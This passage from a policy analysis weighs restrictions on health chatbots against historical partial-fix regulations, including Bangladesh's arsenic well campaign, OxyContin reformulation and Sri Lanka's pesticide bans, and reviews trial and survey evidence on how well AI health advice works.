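Another reply is that it is wrong to ban chatbots to keep people angry enough to demand a clinic. Such a ban works only while people go without help, and works better the more they suffer. It uses today's patients and litigants to help later ones, without asking them. Patients could choose to refuse chatbots as a protest, as workers choose to strike, but a legislator who bans chatbots makes that choice for them.

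The objection is stronger against some reasons for repairing the service first than against others. If a legislator restricts chatbots to stop managers from replacing staff with AI, Carol's going without one is a side effect, and a better rule might avoid it by requiring the managers to keep the staff. But a legislator who wants her to keep complaining needs her to go without help. Hirschman's mechanism therefore gives the weakest moral ground for a restriction, even where it correctly describes how services decline.

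The repair may not come either. Mental health care and schools were already failing many people before ChatGPT existed, and that need did not lead to enough therapists or good schools. Supporters of repair can answer that reform takes decades, and that people without therapists had weaker substitutes, such as self-help books and web searches. Still, the claim that a ban would bring therapists to Carol's county needs evidence that pressure works there, and there is little from the years before chatbots.

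### How much damage would justify a stricter rule

In the worked model, the best strictness for Carol's county is 0.375 if AI use does no damage to the human service. If each AI user instead causes D points of damage to that service, the 0.375 rule is worse than a ban once D passes 2.5, and a ban is the best rule once D reaches 5. A person who loses a therapist loses 10 points, so the 0.375 rule is no better than a ban if one other person loses a therapist for every four people who use the AI.

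The county has too few therapists for that to happen easily. Under the light rule, 6,250 of the 10,000 people who would like a chatbot use one. They include 625 of the 1,000 who would otherwise have seen a therapist, and the model already counts their loss. If every therapist then left, the other 375 would lose their care, which makes D only 0.6 and raises the best strictness to 0.45. For D to reach 2.5, the chatbots would also have to harm many patients who never wanted one, or prevent a repair. A prevented repair would be enough by itself if it would have brought therapists to about 1,560 more people, or had a 17% chance of bringing them to all 9,000 who have none.

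The argument for repairing the institution first is stronger where a service is poor but still reaches many people. If three in ten people would otherwise have had help, the best rule reaches 3,750 people, but it becomes worse than a ban when D passes 1.5. That would happen if 560 of the 1,875 people who still see a therapist, less than a third, lost their place.

Nobody has measured this loss well for AI. NEDA's case shows how many people lost a helpline, but not how many of them turned to Tessa or whether the helpline would have survived without it. In Uganda, the researchers could measure the harm because the nonprofit entered randomly chosen villages, and because they counted health workers, visits and deaths in villages with and without the nonprofit. They found the closed schools only because they also checked a service that the nonprofit had never meant to affect.

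## Earlier regulations that fixed one fault and left another

Researchers have used comparisons like the Ugandan one to evaluate rules that restricted something dangerous without removing the reason people used it. Some of these rules harmed people they should have protected, but a series of bans in Sri Lanka probably saved thousands of lives.

### Bangladesh's red and green wells

Until the 1970s almost all rural Bangladeshis drank surface water, which gave many children fatal diarrhoea. The government, UNICEF and others then paid for millions of shallow tubewells, narrow pipes that bring up groundwater, usually next to the house. In the 1990s scientists discovered arsenic, a natural poison that can cause cancer after years of exposure, in the water from many of them. From 1999 the government and its partners tested about five million wells. They painted the safe ones green and the 1.4 million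 contaminated ones red, and urged families to stop drinking from the red ones. About a fifth of the population switched to another source of water.

The campaign dealt with the arsenic, but the ponds were still full of germs. Water from a distant well also picks up germs from hands and cups on the way home and in storage. Deep wells reach older, arsenic-free groundwater, but they cost about $800, compared with $200 for a shallow well, so few families could build their own.

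*Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water* (Buchmann, Field and colleagues, 2019) measured what the switch did to children in Barisal, a district where nearly everyone with a contaminated well stopped drinking from it. Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that 88% of contaminated wells lie within 100 metres of a clean one, so which neighbour had the contaminated well was largely luck. Using records for 12,277 children, the researchers compared those from the same villages, born before and after the testing, in homes whose nearest well did or did not contain too much arsenic.

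Death rates in the two groups moved together until about 1998 and then separated. After the campaign, children in homes with contaminated wells were 5.2 percentage points more likely to die before five than the comparison predicts, an increase of 46%. The estimated increase for the first year of life, 1.9 points, is too imprecise to rule out no effect. Among families whose wells exceeded the limit, those with the most arsenic fared no worse than those with less. This is consistent with the harm coming from the advice to switch, which all of them received, rather than from the arsenic. Deaths rose sharply in families with no deep well within 400 metres but did not rise measurably in families with several nearby.

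An earlier paper with the same title, by Field, Glennerster and Hussam (2011), put the increase at 27%. It also found, in national survey data, that the harm was just as large where deep wells were available. The later paper, which used records of when and where each deep well in the Barisal villages opened, suggests the harm was smaller where people had access to one.

Another team found that the same campaign helped babies. Keskin, Shastry and Willis (2017), in *Water Quality Awareness and Breastfeeding*, compared villages with more and less arsenic before and after the campaign. Mothers in the worse-affected villages breastfed for longer, especially if they had no clean well nearby, and fewer of their babies died. An earlier version, *Water Quality Awareness and Infant Health* (2014), reports about 13 extra days of breastfeeding per child and about 0.8 fewer deaths per 100 babies before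 the age of six months in a village with average exposure. The two results may be compatible. Breast milk contains little arsenic and few germs, so it could protect a baby whose older brother was drinking stored water. But the studies also make different comparisons. Buchmann and colleagues compare neighbours, so differences between villages are less likely to distort their results.

Research on diarrhoea helps explain why the effect varied. In Matlab, another rural area, children who drank from shallow wells with very little arsenic were 26% more likely to have diarrhoea than those who drank from shallow wells with arsenic above the national limit, according to *Increase in Diarrheal Disease Associated with Arsenic Mitigation in Bangladesh*. A neighbour's green well could therefore carry more germs than the family's own red one. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do Community Water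 Sources Provide Safe Drinking Water?* (Cocciolo, Ghisolfi and colleagues, 2021), new community deep wells reduced exposure to arsenic but not to faecal contamination, because the water became dirty again on the way home and possibly in storage.

Goel, Ziade and colleagues (2026) sent health workers to households in Matlab between 2018 and 2019 for *Deep Tubewell Use and Child Diarrhea in Rural Bangladesh*. They found 17% less diarrhoea among small children in homes that used deep wells than in homes that used shallow ones. People in Matlab walk about 63 metres to a deep well, and people in Barisal probably walk much farther. The same advice to switch wells could help a family near a good alternative but harm a family without one nearby.

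The findings for adults have changed the most. Buchmann and colleagues found that adults in contaminated households had a 27% higher risk of dying after the switch, and questioned whether officials should still discourage shallow wells. But a study published in November 2025 followed nearly 12,000 adults in Araihazar, a third area, for about two decades and measured the arsenic in their urine. NIH's *Arsenic reduction linked to lower risk of death* (2025) reports that people whose levels fell from high to low were half as likely to die of chronic disease as people whose levels stayed high.

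Those adults were not randomly assigned to cleaner water. Buchmann and colleagues had criticised an earlier study in Araihazar because its cleaner villages were also richer, but the new study adjusts for education, smoking and socioeconomic status. Timing may matter more, because Buchmann and colleagues' adult records end in 2010, about a decade after the campaign, and arsenic cancers can take at least that long to appear. The campaign may therefore have caused children's deaths in its first years and prevented adults' deaths later. Neither study combines the two effects, so the campaign's overall effect on deaths is still unknown.

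### The pill that was harder to crush

OxyContin is an opioid painkiller that releases its dose over twelve hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced an FDA-approved version that is hard to crush or dissolve, and stopped shipping the old one. Of these cases, this is the closest to an AI guardrail, because the company built the limit into the product for every user at once. The change did not affect patients who swallowed the pill whole.

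Misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40%, but the people who had been misusing it were still addicted. In a small survey of 153 of them, a third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped misusing drugs altogether.

The change was nationwide, so there was no unaffected state to use as a comparison. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been beforehand. Before 2010, heroin deaths had the same level and trend in high-misuse and low-misuse states. The year after the new pill arrived, deaths began to rise faster in the high-misuse states. For each percentage point by which misuse fell, a state had 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. Misuse of other painkillers didn't predict the rise, and leaving out Florida, which was closing clinics that sold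 prescriptions, made little difference.

Applied to the whole country, these estimates imply that the new pill caused up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013, assuming that differences between states carry over to the national trend. Other researchers have objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues also see a slight rise in deaths from 2007, but it can't explain the sudden break in the trend in 2010.

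Total overdose deaths did not change over those years, because the extra heroin deaths roughly cancelled out the deaths that the new pill prevented. Governments at the time put most of their effort into limiting the supply of opioids rather than treating addiction, which is why people switched to another drug when the pill was made harder.

### New Hampshire's three prescriptions

Medicaid is the US public health insurance for poor people. In September 1981, New Hampshire's programme began paying for no more than three prescriptions per patient per month to control spending. Soumerai, Avorn and colleagues (1987), in *Payment Restrictions for Prescription Drugs under Medicaid*, counted 27 state programmes that limited payments per patient. The cap saved money on drugs but did nothing about the illnesses they treated. A woman with diabetes, heart failure and asthma might need five medicines,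 and the cap applied equally to the pill that kept her out of hospital and one she could skip.

A Harvard team led by the health researcher Stephen Soumerai compared New Hampshire's patients with similar patients in New Jersey, which had no prescription cap. Their data covered July 1980 to June 1983, before, during and after the cap, according to the Pink Sheet, a trade publication on drug regulation. Before the cap, nursing homes in the two states admitted such patients at the same rate. The Harvard Crimson (1991) reported that during the cap New Hampshire's patients filled 35% fewer prescriptions and entered nursing homes twice as often as New Jersey's. In July 1982 New Hampshire replaced the cap with a system in which patients paid part of the cost, and admissions fell.

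Admissions rose and fell with the rule, so another cause is unlikely. The researchers thought the extra nursing home care might have cost the state as much as it saved on drugs, or more. *Unintended Outcomes of Medicaid Drug Cost-Containment Policies on the Chronically Mentally Ill*, a later review by Soumerai, described a similar pattern among mentally ill patients, who used fewer medicines under the cap and spent more time in hospital care. The cap was the most complete failure of these regulations, since it may not even have saved money, which was its purpose.

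### India's ban on child labour

In 1986 India barred children under 14 from certain jobs and regulated their work in others. The law did not address the poverty that had led them to work.

Employers who risk a fine for hiring children may pay them less. Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a day, the parents earn 70, and a child earns the other 30 by working three hours at 10 rupees an hour. If the ban cuts the child's pay to 7.5 rupees an hour, the child has to work four hours to earn the same 30 rupees, or a younger sister goes to work as well. These numbers are invented, but economists had proposed this mechanism in theory. It applies only to families close to the least they can live on. A better-off family whose child earns less would probably take the child out of work.

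Bharadwaj, Lakdawala and Li, in *Perverse Consequences of Well-Intentioned Regulation*, tested this with employment surveys from before and after the ban. They mainly compared children of the same age whose siblings were above or below the legal working age. For example, the ban made a ten-year-old's family poorer if the child had a 13-year-old brother, but not if the brother was 15. They found that after the ban children became relatively more likely to work, and their wages fell relative to adults' wages.

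The 2013 version of *Perverse Consequences of Well Intentioned Regulation* said that child labour rose and child wages fell. The later wording adds "relatively", which is more careful because child labour could have been declining across India for other reasons, but more slowly among the children the ban affected. In that case the ban still did harm, even though fewer children were working than before. The three economists also wrote on VoxEU, a site for economic research, that their result is not an argument against every policy on child labour. They pointed to cash payments to families and spending on schools, which deal with the reason children work.

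### Child care standards, good for some areas and bad for others

US states set minimum standards for child care centres, such as a limit on the number of children per caregiver. A caregiver with eight toddlers at $150 a week each brings in $1,200 a week. If the state lowers the limit to four, she brings in $600, and the centre has to raise its fees, pay her less or close. Parents in a rich suburb may accept the higher fees, but parents in a poor neighbourhood often can't afford them.

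The effect on quality is uncertain in theory as well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank usually hostile to such rules, points out that a stricter limit gives each child more attention but may lower wages and so attract worse caregivers. However, parents who trust the standard may be more willing to use a centre, much as in Leland's model of licensing.

Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, followed individual child care centres and local markets over time to control for lasting differences between states. They found that regulation reduced the number of centres, especially in lower-income areas, and raised the quality of care, especially in higher-income areas. Only nine states changed their limits on children per caregiver during the ten-year study, so the estimates depend on few changes.

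An average would hide what happened here. A regulator who looked only at surviving centres would see better care at nearly all of them and could call the rule a success, because the centres that closed can no longer be inspected. The rule's effect on the children who lost their places depends on who looked after them next, which may have been a grandmother, a neighbour or nobody. Any study of AI rules would have the same problem if it looked only at people who still had access to the product.

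### Sri Lanka's pesticide bans

Sri Lanka's suicide rate rose eightfold between 1950 and 1995, to 47 per 100,000 people. Many of those who died had swallowed pesticides, which farming families kept at home. The government restricted the import and sale of the most toxic pesticides in 1995 and 1998. By 2005 the suicide rate had halved, and there were 19,800 fewer suicides in 1996–2005 than in the previous ten years, according to Medical Xpress (2007). Unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and war didn't appear to explain the fall.

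The government then phased out three more pesticides between 2008 and 2011. *Suicide prevention through means restriction* reports that from 2011 to 2015, deaths from pesticides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 and suicides overall fell from 18.3 to 14.3. Subtracting pesticide deaths from the total shows that suicides by all other means rose only from 9.8 to 10.1. Few people switched methods, and the fall in overall suicides was about nine-tenths as large as the fall in pesticide deaths.

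The bans on highly toxic pesticides did nothing about the despair or anger behind suicide attempts. Farmers switched to less toxic pesticides, which Our World in Data describes as part of the reason the policy worked. Hospitals admitted more people who had poisoned themselves with medicines, which is a burden on a stretched health service. But these substitutes killed a smaller share of the people who took them, and many survived.

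The method here is weaker than in the other cases because there was no comparison group without the bans. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975-2012* shows that rates among people aged 17 to 25 began to fall in the early 1980s, well before the bans of the 1990s, so something else was probably helping. Still, rates fell in every age group only after all the most toxic pesticides had gone, and the fall was in deaths that the bans could have affected.

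### Training village practitioners in West Bengal

In rural India, people without medical training who call themselves doctors handle up to three-quarters of primary care visits, though the law forbids them to practise. Das, Chowdhury and colleagues report in *The impact of training informal health care providers in India* that these providers are also the only health care nearby in most villages of Rajasthan, Madhya Pradesh and West Bengal. In the part of West Bengal the study covered, 11 public clinics served 203 villages.

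Enforcing the law against informal practitioners would remove bad care but leave many villages with none. Das and colleagues tested the opposite policy by recruiting 304 practitioners and offering medical training to a randomly chosen group of them. The Indian Medical Association had worried that training would encourage practitioners to break more rules. Chicago Policy Review's *Is Training Informal Healthcare Providers The Solution to India's Doctor Shortage?* (2017) reports that the trial found no sign of this, and that most aspects of care stayed the same or improved. The state could train 360 practitioners for the cost of hiring 11 doctors. West Bengal's government decided to expand the scheme.

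The training's one clear failure was that it didn't stop the practitioners from prescribing too many drugs, including antibiotics. In Asian Scientist's *Training Informal Healthcare Providers In India*, the economist Abhijit Banerjee, one of the researchers, explains that patients feel cheated if they leave without medicine and that the practitioners earn money by selling it. The training added to the practitioners' knowledge but left them with a financial reason to ignore some of what they learned.

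The trial compared trained practitioners with untrained ones, so it can't show what a strictly enforced ban would have done. It does show that training untrained practitioners was an alternative to banning them or leaving them alone.

### Why some partial fixes did harm and others didn't

| Rule or programme | Fault it addressed | Fault it left | What people turned to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
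| Well testing, Bangladesh, from 1999 | Arsenic | Germs in ponds and stored water | Deep wells, neighbours' wells, ponds | More deaths of young children in Barisal; fewer deaths among adults whose arsenic fell in Araihazar |
| New OxyContin pill, US, 2010 | Pills that were easy to crush | Addiction | Heroin and other opioids | More heroin deaths, no change in overdose deaths overall |
| Prescription cap, New Hampshire, 1981–82 | Drug spending | Chronic illness | Nursing homes and hospitals | Twice New Jersey's rate of nursing home admissions |
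| Child labour ban, India, 1986 | Legal employment of children | Family poverty | More child work, for less pay | More child work relative to children the ban affected less |
| Child care standards, US states | Low quality | Parents' low incomes | Not measured | Fewer centres in poorer areas, better care in richer ones |
| Pesticide bans, Sri Lanka, 1995–2011 | Very toxic pesticides | Distress behind suicide attempts | Less toxic pesticides, medicines | Far fewer suicides |
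| Practitioner training, West Bengal | Lack of medical knowledge | Profit from selling drugs | The same practitioners | Care the same or better, still too many drugs |

The OxyContin and pesticide policies each made a dangerous product harder to get but ignored the reason people took it. In Sri Lanka the remaining pesticides were less deadly than the ones the government removed, while in the United States people could turn to heroin, which was more dangerous than the pill. One of the most useful things a regulator can learn before restricting a product is how dangerous the likely substitute is.

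Acting on the second fault also helped where anyone did it. An aid project built over 9,000 deep wells in Bangladesh, and in the Barisal villages the average number of deep wells rose from four in 2000 to seven in 2007. Children who lived near them seem to have escaped the extra deaths. But the timing was wrong for many families, because testers painted wells red years before some villages had an alternative. The government made this worse with its 2004 policy, which favored surface water over groundwater, partly because it feared that arsenic would reach the deep wells. Buchmann and colleagues call that fear unfounded. A government doesn't always have to repair the second fault itself. In Sri Lanka, it needed only to make sure that farmers had something else to spray.

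Nearly all the harm fell on people with few options. New Hampshire's cap hurt frail, poor, elderly people who couldn't pay for a fourth prescription. Child care centres closed mainly in poorer areas, and India's ban should have pushed only the poorest families into sending more children to work. Bangladesh is a partial exception. Rich and poor people in the same village were about equally likely to have a red well, and the harm depended on how far they lived from a deep one. A regulator who used income to find the people at risk there would have missed many of them. An AI regulator would make the same mistake by assuming that only poor people lack a therapist, since Carol has a job and insurance and still can't get an appointment.

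Another condition is that the restricted thing was doing people a lot of good. In Bangladesh, shallow wells kept children away from germs, and in New Hampshire, the medicines helped old people keep living at home. When something does little good, replacing it with a poor substitute may do no harm.

### Why famous cases mislead

These cases can't show how often partial fixes do harm, because researchers like to write about rules that backfired, journals like to publish the results, and teachers repeat the best examples for decades. A rule that works as intended seldom gets an article unless its success is dramatic, as in Sri Lanka.

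Suppose a country passes 1,000 safety rules and 50 of them do more harm than good. Researchers publish one article on each of 30 harmful rules and 45 of the others. Someone who reads all 75 articles would conclude that 40% of safety rules backfire, when the true figure is 5%. The table above has the same weakness. Its mix of failures and successes reflects which cases are worth telling, so it doesn't show how often safety rules fail.

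Reviews of a whole class of rules are a better guide than single cases. *A Critical Analysis of Studies of State Drug Reimbursement Policies* covers limits on what Medicaid pays for, and lists both their intended benefits, such as less overuse and fewer side effects, and the ways they can go wrong. Soumerai concluded that very few policies for containing drug costs reduce unneeded care while preserving essential care. That conclusion applies to limits on payment for medicines, though, and even a review can include only the rules that somebody studied.

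Large effects also attract attention, and later work often changes them. The Bangladeshi estimate rose from 27% to 46%, and evidence on adults then reopened the question of whether the campaign was a mistake. A legislator who had read only the 2019 paper might have told people to go back to the red wells.

### How well the cases fit AI

These precedents fit AI rules most closely when a rule covers one product and leaves a similar one available on the same phone. If Carol's state bans therapy apps, she can still open a general assistant. She is better off if the assistant is safer than the app, as the remaining pesticides in Sri Lanka were safer than the banned ones. If the assistant is more likely to flatter her or miss a crisis, the ban harms her, as the new pill harmed people who moved on to heroin. Legislators who voted to ban therapy apps had little evidence about whether general assistants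 are safer.

The OxyContin case is also a good comparison for AI guardrails. When a company makes its assistant refuse questions about medicine doses, some users will ask a search engine or a forum, and some will find a model with fewer limits. The company sees fewer risky conversations, just as the surveys showed less misuse of OxyContin, but it can't see what people did next. Researchers could use Alpert and colleagues' method to study this, comparing places where many people had been asking the assistant such questions with places where few had, and looking at calls to poison centres before and after the change.

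But Carol can put down her phone, whereas everyone must drink water every day and a person addicted to opioids suffers without them. Many people who lose a therapy app may do without one, so bad substitutes could do less harm than in these cases, but the loss of whatever good the app did could be larger. Heavy users of companion apps may be more like the OxyContin group.

The benefits of chatbots are also less certain. Doctors understood the benefits of the medicines that the New Hampshire patients lost. If a chatbot does very little for Carol, cases where a restriction took away something valuable don't apply to her.

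AI products are easier to improve than wells or village practitioners. Removing arsenic from water is so expensive that few people in Bangladesh do it, whereas a developer can change a model's answers for all its users at once. This makes West Bengal's approach, improving the provider people already use, more practical for AI than it was for medicine. But the practitioners there learned to treat patients better and still kept selling unnecessary drugs, because that was how they earned their living. Similarly, a rule that requires a chatbot to have better medical knowledge could leave it flattering users if flattery is what brings them back.

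The last difference is how quickly the product changes. Soumerai's team published its study nine years after New Hampshire dropped the cap. The first estimate of child deaths in Bangladesh came about twelve years after the testing began, and the long study of adults took more than twenty. AI companies replace their models several times a year, so even a three-year study would be about a chatbot that Carol could no longer use.

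## Evidence from health care

Most finished trials of AI in health care tested models from 2024 or early 2025, but they still provide the best available measurements of two quantities in the worked model. The first, *a*, is the share of AI users who would otherwise have had human help. The second, *b*, is how much better or worse off an unrestricted AI leaves someone who has no help.

### Who would otherwise have seen a doctor

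In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had asked an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. KFF, a health policy organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March 2026. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a health professional, and 18% that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Both figures were higher among users with incomes under $40,000 (32% and 25%) and among users under 30 (29% and 38%). But the most common major reason, at 65%, was wanting a quick answer, which people with good access to care might also want.

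A larger survey by West Health, a group of nonprofits concerned with the cost of care, and the polling company Gallup asked 5,660 adults between October and December 2025 about the past 30 days. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports that 14% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, and 16% because they couldn't access a doctor or other provider. Inability to pay was a reason for 32% of those earning under $24,000 a year and 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Among all recent users, 42% wanted help outside normal hours, as Carol does.

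The survey also found that 84% of recent users still saw a provider, but that because of what the AI told them, 14% did not see a provider they would otherwise have seen. If each of those people lost a useful visit, *a* is about 0.14. West Health projects this to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of 66 million Americans who have used AI for health questions, since 14% of 66 million is about 9 million.

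KFF's figures seem to imply far more substitution, but they probably include many people who never planned to see a professional. Of the people who had asked a chatbot about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a professional, and of those who had asked about their mental health, 58% did not. A man who asks about a sore knee he would otherwise have ignored is part of the 42%, but he has not skipped a visit.

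The reasons people give for using AI are weak evidence of what they would have done without it. A woman who says she couldn't afford a doctor might have gone to a free clinic, and one who says she wanted a quick answer might have had no doctor to ask. Respondents could also give several reasons, and their answers don't show which one was decisive. The question about skipped visits is better because it is directly about the alternative, but people have to guess what they would have done, and some may attribute to AI a choice they had already made. The question also leaves out visits that AI prompted. In the same survey, 22% of users said AI had helped them identify a health problem earlier, and some of them may have gone to a doctor because of it.

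### Patients who ask a chatbot themselves

People without a doctor usually search the web instead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with the sources people normally use at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers gave the scenarios to 1,298 UK adults, randomly assigned to use one of three AI models or their own sources, which for most people meant a search engine or what they already knew.

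When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. People using their own sources had 1.76 times the odds of the model users, so they named one a little under half the time. All groups chose the right response around 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

*SymptomAI* (2026), which describes an AI agent for assessing everyday symptoms, attributes most of the drop to incomplete or misleading information from users. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message did leave out necessary information. But the models also named about two possible conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were little better at picking out the right ones. When two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around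 the brain, the models correctly advised one to seek emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

On this evidence, a chatbot was no better than a web search for deciding where to seek care and somewhat worse for working out what was wrong. However, the participants were acting as patients, and a real patient can answer a follow-up question about her own pain better than someone working from a description. The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are also old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but a lack of knowledge wasn't the problem here, so they would do better mainly if their questions to users were better.

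Someone who loses access to a chatbot and searches the web instead will often read an AI's answer anyway. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report that 55% of recent users in the West Health-Gallup survey got health information from AI tools built into web searches, such as Google's AI summaries.

Many chatbot users want help with triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. In KFF's poll, 41% of users said a major reason for asking a chatbot was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. In a structured test that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT dedicated to health, recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. In a county with few doctors, unnecessary visits take appointments from people who are seriously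 ill. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that a test's format affects how much failure researchers find. The original test used written cases, so it can't show what a worried person would do with the answers.

For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. The median was 6, but the share of health conversations that scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk, ranged from 21% in Nigeria to 26% in Pakistan. The high-risk share was 33% to 48% for questions about symptoms and conditions, and 8%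 to 12% for general health information.

The high-risk share rose by another 13 to 17 percentage points when the judge also had access to what each user had told ChatGPT in earlier conversations. Advice to fast, for instance, may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone with an ulcer. Newer models did not do clearly better. The high-risk share rose steadily from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although people may have asked the newer models harder questions. It fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria.

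The study gives no estimate of *b*, because it doesn't compare ChatGPT with what these users would have done instead, such as asking a pharmacist or a relative. The scoring also assumes to some extent that a professional is available. The judge's criteria included whether an answer had adequate safeguards, and a common fault was not referring the user to a professional. This is serious if there is a clinic in the next street. But if the nearest doctor is a day's journey away and the illness is minor, a referral may do little for the user, and an answer without one may be no more dangerous.

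### AI that advises a clinic worker

Many rules let AI work only through a human professional. Two African trials tested that arrangement with professionals who were not doctors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, where patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use a record system in which GPT-4o automatically commented on their notes during each consultation, and 51 to use the same system without the comments. Experts then judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

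Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. But the main estimate, an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, means the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI. The two results conflict because the officers with the AI were distributed differently across clinics from those without it. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%.

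An uneven mix of patients between clinics can reverse a result. In an invented example, one clinic treats difficult cases and another treats easy ones. At the difficult clinic, treatment fails for 21 of 700 patients with AI (3%) and 12 of 300 without it (4%). At the easy clinic, it fails for 3 of 300 with AI (1%) and 8 of 700 without it (1.1%). The failure rate is lower with AI at both clinics, but across both it is 24 per 1,000 with AI and 20 per 1,000 without it, because most of the AI patients were at the difficult clinic. The adjusted estimate in the Kenyan trial allows for differences between clinics and between officers, and the result leaned towards the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics.

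The trial still doesn't show that the AI helped. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are consistent with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The AI cost about four cents a patient, and antibiotic costs were about 15 cents lower with it, so even a benefit this small would be worth having if it is real. The clinics already audited their staff's work, so the AI may have had less to improve than it would in a worse clinic.

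*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked the quality of care more directly. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, and revised it after reading an AI model's comments. A doctor then examined and treated each patient separately, so neither plan affected anyone's care. Afterwards the doctor rated both plans. For about 450 patients, the plans were in random order and the doctor didn't know which was which.

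The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after using the AI and said it helped them give better care in 95% of cases. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans and in nearly as many of the revised ones. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38%, but the number of tests the doctors thought useless rose by more than a quarter. Laboratory results showed that the AI led health workers to order fewer unneeded malaria tests but more unneeded tests for anaemia and urinary infections, without finding more people who had these conditions.

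Academic doctors who never met the patients reviewed the notes of 59 whose plans the treating doctors had rated especially badly, or whose ratings had changed sharply between the two plans. They found errors in 63% of the original plans. That share was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans, but the treating doctors saw no clear improvement for the same 59 patients. Much of the disagreement seems to concern people with high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating doctors may have known better what their patients would keep up.

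In the Kenyan trial too, reviewers thought the notes of officers with AI were much better, but patients' outcomes were about the same. A regulator who judges an AI by the records it helps to produce will probably overrate it. The doctors in Kano weren't a perfect standard either. About 11% of the adults checked for anaemia had it, and the doctors had ordered a test for fewer than one in ten of these anaemic adults. They found an error in 64% of health workers' plans, which shows how flawed the alternative to AI advice can be in such places. That rate isn't comparable with the one-in-five figure for high-risk ChatGPT conversations, because different judges were looking for different things, but it shows that a risk rate means little without the rate for the alternative.

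Both trials also give reason to doubt that human approval filters out bad advice. In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and rated 92% of its comments as safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in a fifth of these cases, and the experts judged their decisions about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. The Nigerian health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the doctor's. These workers were free to ignore the AI. A law that made them legally responsible for its advice might make them more careful, but it would not give them more medical training.

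### Therapy chatbots against a waiting list

Many trials of therapy chatbots compare the chatbot with no treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College built Therabot, the best-known chatbot tested this way. They recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

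Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among users of the chatbot Therabot who had depression. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%. These figures overstate the chatbot's effect because some users would have improved without it. Therabot also differed from the products most people use. The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, notes that Therabot took over 100,000 hours of human work to develop and that the trial prompted participants to use it every day. The researchers warn that generative AI can endanger users in a crisis if no clinician is overseeing it, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

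State laws mostly ban apps sold as therapy and leave general assistants alone, so it matters which of the two works better. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 147 adults to three weeks of ChatMind (an AI therapy app), three weeks of ordinary ChatGPT, or no treatment. On one common questionnaire, depression fell in both chatbot groups by a little under half a standard deviation more than in the untreated group. With a difference of that size, a typical chatbot user would be less depressed than about two-thirds of the untreated group. The trial found no clear effect on anxiety, well-being or another depression questionnaire.

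ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT on any measure, and only 39% of its group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. The trial gives no reason to think that users would lose much, or be safer, if a state banned the therapy app and they moved to ChatGPT. But this pilot study was too small to detect a modest difference between the two products. Participants rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in. Many probably joined through a wellness app with the same parent company as ChatMind.

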